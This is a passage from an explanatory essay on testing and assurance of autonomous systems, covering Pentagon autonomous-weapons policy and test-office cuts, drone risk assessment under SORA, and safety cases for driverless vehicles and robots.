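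Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Some supervised defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect a base from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but as written, the waiver does not cover the testing requirements.

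The directive also covers changes to a weapon after its first operational tests. Testers must check that new software has not degraded critical safety features, and look for new operating states. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, they may have to retest the whole system. Waymo's school-bus failure shows why such a rule is needed. Before fielding the weapon, the military must also have a way to monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

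A separate Pentagon manual from December 2024, DoD Manual 5000.101, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how he would offset the risks of an update that shortened testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes Gallego's warning about friendly fire and harm to civilians. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. The deadline was 3 September, but as of December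 the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

### Fewer testers and faster updates

"Sufficient confidence" means little unless someone outside the development team judges it. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to provide that outside judgment, after failures including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and the M16 rifle, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The office reviews test plans for major weapons and reports on whether the weapons work.

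In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop any work the law did not require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later reviewed the effects. According to GAO figures in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, and the number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. The number of programmes per civilian position rose from about two to nearly six, not counting military staff and contractors.

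GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Fast-track programmes get even less independent scrutiny. Only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes were on the oversight list in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

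The Pentagon is trying to update its autonomous systems faster. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring together the people who buy drones, build them and use them in combat. He said the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating, and says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

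The directive would apply to the new command, since it covers the whole department and every method of buying weapons. It requires testers to check each software change, so faster updates mean more testing. Unless the command brings its own testers, test organisations will have to do this work, and their independent overseer has just lost most of its civilian positions.

### The argument over speed

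Hegseth called the test office's extra work redundant and said it slowed the fielding of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force made a similar argument, citing bureaucracy and a "fast-moving threat".

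Delaying deployment can lead to deaths. Suppose a base faces ten drone attacks a month and its present defences stop 40 per cent of them. A new system should stop 70 per cent, but there is a one-in-four chance that it has a hidden fault and will stop only 30 per cent. On average it would stop 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60 per cent. If the base tested the system for six more months instead of installing it at once, it would therefore suffer about 12 more successful attacks. Opponents may also change tactics during a long test, so its results may be out of date by the time it ends.

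That calculation leaves out what else the fault might do. If the fault makes the system fire at friendly aircraft, installing it early could be much worse than waiting. Someone also has to estimate the one-in-four figure, and a team that wants its system in service has a reason to estimate it too low. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accept that the cuts could speed up fielding, but warn of losing independent oversight. Without it, troops may receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", a phrase quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A commander can work around a known weakness, for instance by switching the system off when friendly aircraft are near, but not one that nobody has recorded.

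Testing can be both fast and independent. In a separate report, the GAO recommended involving testers from the start, testing in repeated rounds, which requires staff, and using digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular system. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support removing old barriers to military AI but argue that the Pentagon has not built up its ability to evaluate what it adopts. They point out that the Pentagon now requires the most advanced AI models to be adopted within 30 days of release. It also has a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law.

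Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of it. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's review process into law, add criteria for testing, and create a central record of failures and near misses. The bill would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

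### Drones beyond the operator's sight

Civil aviation authorities have gone further in matching the evidence they require to the harm a failure could cause. In Europe, an operator who wants to fly a drone out of sight usually needs an authorisation based on the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. The target is no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. For example, if one crash in 1,000 would kill somebody, the operator may lose control of the drone no more than once per 1,000 flight hours.

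SORA turns this reasoning into tables. In version 2.5, the operator first finds a ground risk class from the drone's size, its speed and the number of people living below. A drone up to 3 metres across, flying over countryside with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, is in class 4. The operator then assesses the chance of meeting other aircraft. If that chance is low, the flight needs assurance level III on a scale from I to VI. Level III corresponds to losing control no more than once in 1,000 hours.

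A parachute that makes the impact less dangerous can reduce the ground risk by one class. The flight then needs only level II, which corresponds to one loss of control in 100 hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate through flights alone takes about 300 hours without a loss of control, compared with 3,000 for level III. The operator must show that the parachute works, but that may be much easier than flying another 2,700 hours.

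For most operators, the failure rate is partly measured in flight and partly inferred from good practice. Operators demonstrate good practice by meeting a list of safety objectives, which cover matters such as maintenance, crew training and loss of the radio link. The quality of evidence required rises with the risk. Some objectives need only the operator's own declaration, others require test results or analysis, and the most demanding require an independent body to check the evidence.

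The inference holds only under ordinary conditions. A drone that has lost control once in 1,000 hours over quiet farmland may lose control much more often near the Baltic coast, where jamming is common. A rate per flight hour also does not show whether failures share a cause, as they did when almost 90 drones came down in Sydney. Authorities therefore rely on operators to report accidents and serious incidents, and can change or withdraw an authorisation.

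In the United States, operators have generally needed individual waivers to fly small drones out of sight. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed standard rules, known as Part 108, to replace these waivers. Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet accepted technical standards, and operators would need a permit or a certificate, depending on the risk. Where they could fly would depend partly on how many people are below. This would make approval faster and more predictable, but the value of these declarations as evidence would depend largely on whether the standards cover the failures that matter.

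### Safety cases for driverless vehicles

A driverless car meets far more people than a drone over farmland, and the situations it may face are too varied to cover in a short table. Developers instead write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument divides a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. The AERoS process for swarms produces such an argument.

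The same structure can support a claim about performance. Suppose the operators of the basement robot claim that it has at least a 0.8 chance of finding the container within 60 seconds. They might rest this on three smaller claims:

- In the model, the program has at least a 0.8 chance of success. The evidence is the VIPARS prediction of 0.85.
- The model predicts the real robot's performance accurately. The evidence is the 88 successes in 106 laboratory runs.
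- The basement resembles the laboratory in everything that affects the robot. The operators have only a floor plan.

The main claim depends on all three supporting claims, and the third has almost no evidence behind it. More laboratory runs would strengthen the second claim but not the third. Setting out the argument this way shows the operators what to find out next, such as whether the floor is wet.

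UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, describes what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. It lists hazards and other topics that developers must address, including sensor faults, unusual road users and software updates. It does not require a set number of test miles or a single test method, so developers have to justify their own choices, and an independent assessor checks the case. If the assessor accepts a weak argument, a company can follow UL 4600 and still have a car that drives badly.

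Under the standard, developers also define *safety performance indicators*, measurements of what happens on the road that would show that a claim in the case is false. If a company claims that its cars stop for school buses, one indicator could be the number of times a car passes a school bus whose lights are flashing. Just a few such events would show that the claim needs attention, even if nobody was hurt.

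Governments differ in how much safety evidence they examine before cars go on sale. Under the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, authorities audit how the manufacturer manages safety, examine its documents and test the vehicle on tracks and roads. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must report safety problems. The rules include a suggested target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. The tests are far shorter than that, so the manufacturer has to use them to argue that the car meets the target without measuring its death rate directly.

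UN Regulation 157 allows cars to drive themselves in lane on motorway-type roads, and specifies tests such as reacting to a vehicle that cuts in. Countries working through the UN have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, based on audits, a safety case, physical tests and monitoring in service. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard, so regulators must decide how to measure carefulness.

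The US federal government does not approve driverless cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover areas such as brakes and crash protection but include no general test of driving. Some states, such as California, also require permits. Most federal scrutiny comes after deployment, through mandatory crash reports, investigations and recalls. This lets companies improve their cars quickly, but other road users may be the first to encounter a fault.

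### Combining the evidence

A safety case is stronger if its evidence comes from methods with different weaknesses. Webster, Western and colleagues published a useful example involving a robot that hands objects to people, although it covers one task and is not a full case for deployment. The robot should release the object only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at it, has a hand in the right place and is pulling on it.

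The researchers used probabilistic model checking to explore every sequence of events in a simplified model. A simulation added the movements and geometry that the model left out, but could cover only some of the possible sequences. Experiments with a real robot and real people included physical effects and human behaviour missing from both the model and the simulation, but there were even fewer runs.

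When the results disagreed, the team looked for the reason, corrected a model or a requirement, and repeated the work until they agreed. A disagreement might show that people hold an object for longer than the model allows. Comparing the three methods in this way is more informative than using them separately, because each can reveal errors in the others.

But once researchers have adjusted a model to match an experiment, that experiment no longer tests the model, and they need new runs to check the corrected version. Lyons and Arkin's team avoided this problem in some later trials by using separate groups for predictions and robot runs. The methods can also agree because they share a mistake. If the designers never considered that a person might let go after taking hold, the model, the simulation and the experiments could all leave it out.

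### How an argument can hide doubt

The most serious criticism of safety cases comes from an official inquiry into the loss of a crewed aircraft. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, yet the work passed as complete.

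Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage this bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. She recommends that they try to show it is unsafe. For the basement robot, that means looking for a floor or lighting condition that makes it fail, instead of collecting another 100 successful laboratory runs.

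Some researchers have tried to make the doubt visible by giving each claim a numerical confidence and calculating the confidence in the whole argument. Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, showed that the proposed calculations can give implausible results, and found little evidence that any of them is trustworthy in practice. A single figure can also hide the weakest claim. If the operators assigned confidence levels of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 to the three claims about the basement, the average would be 0.72, although the argument cannot be stronger than its third claim.
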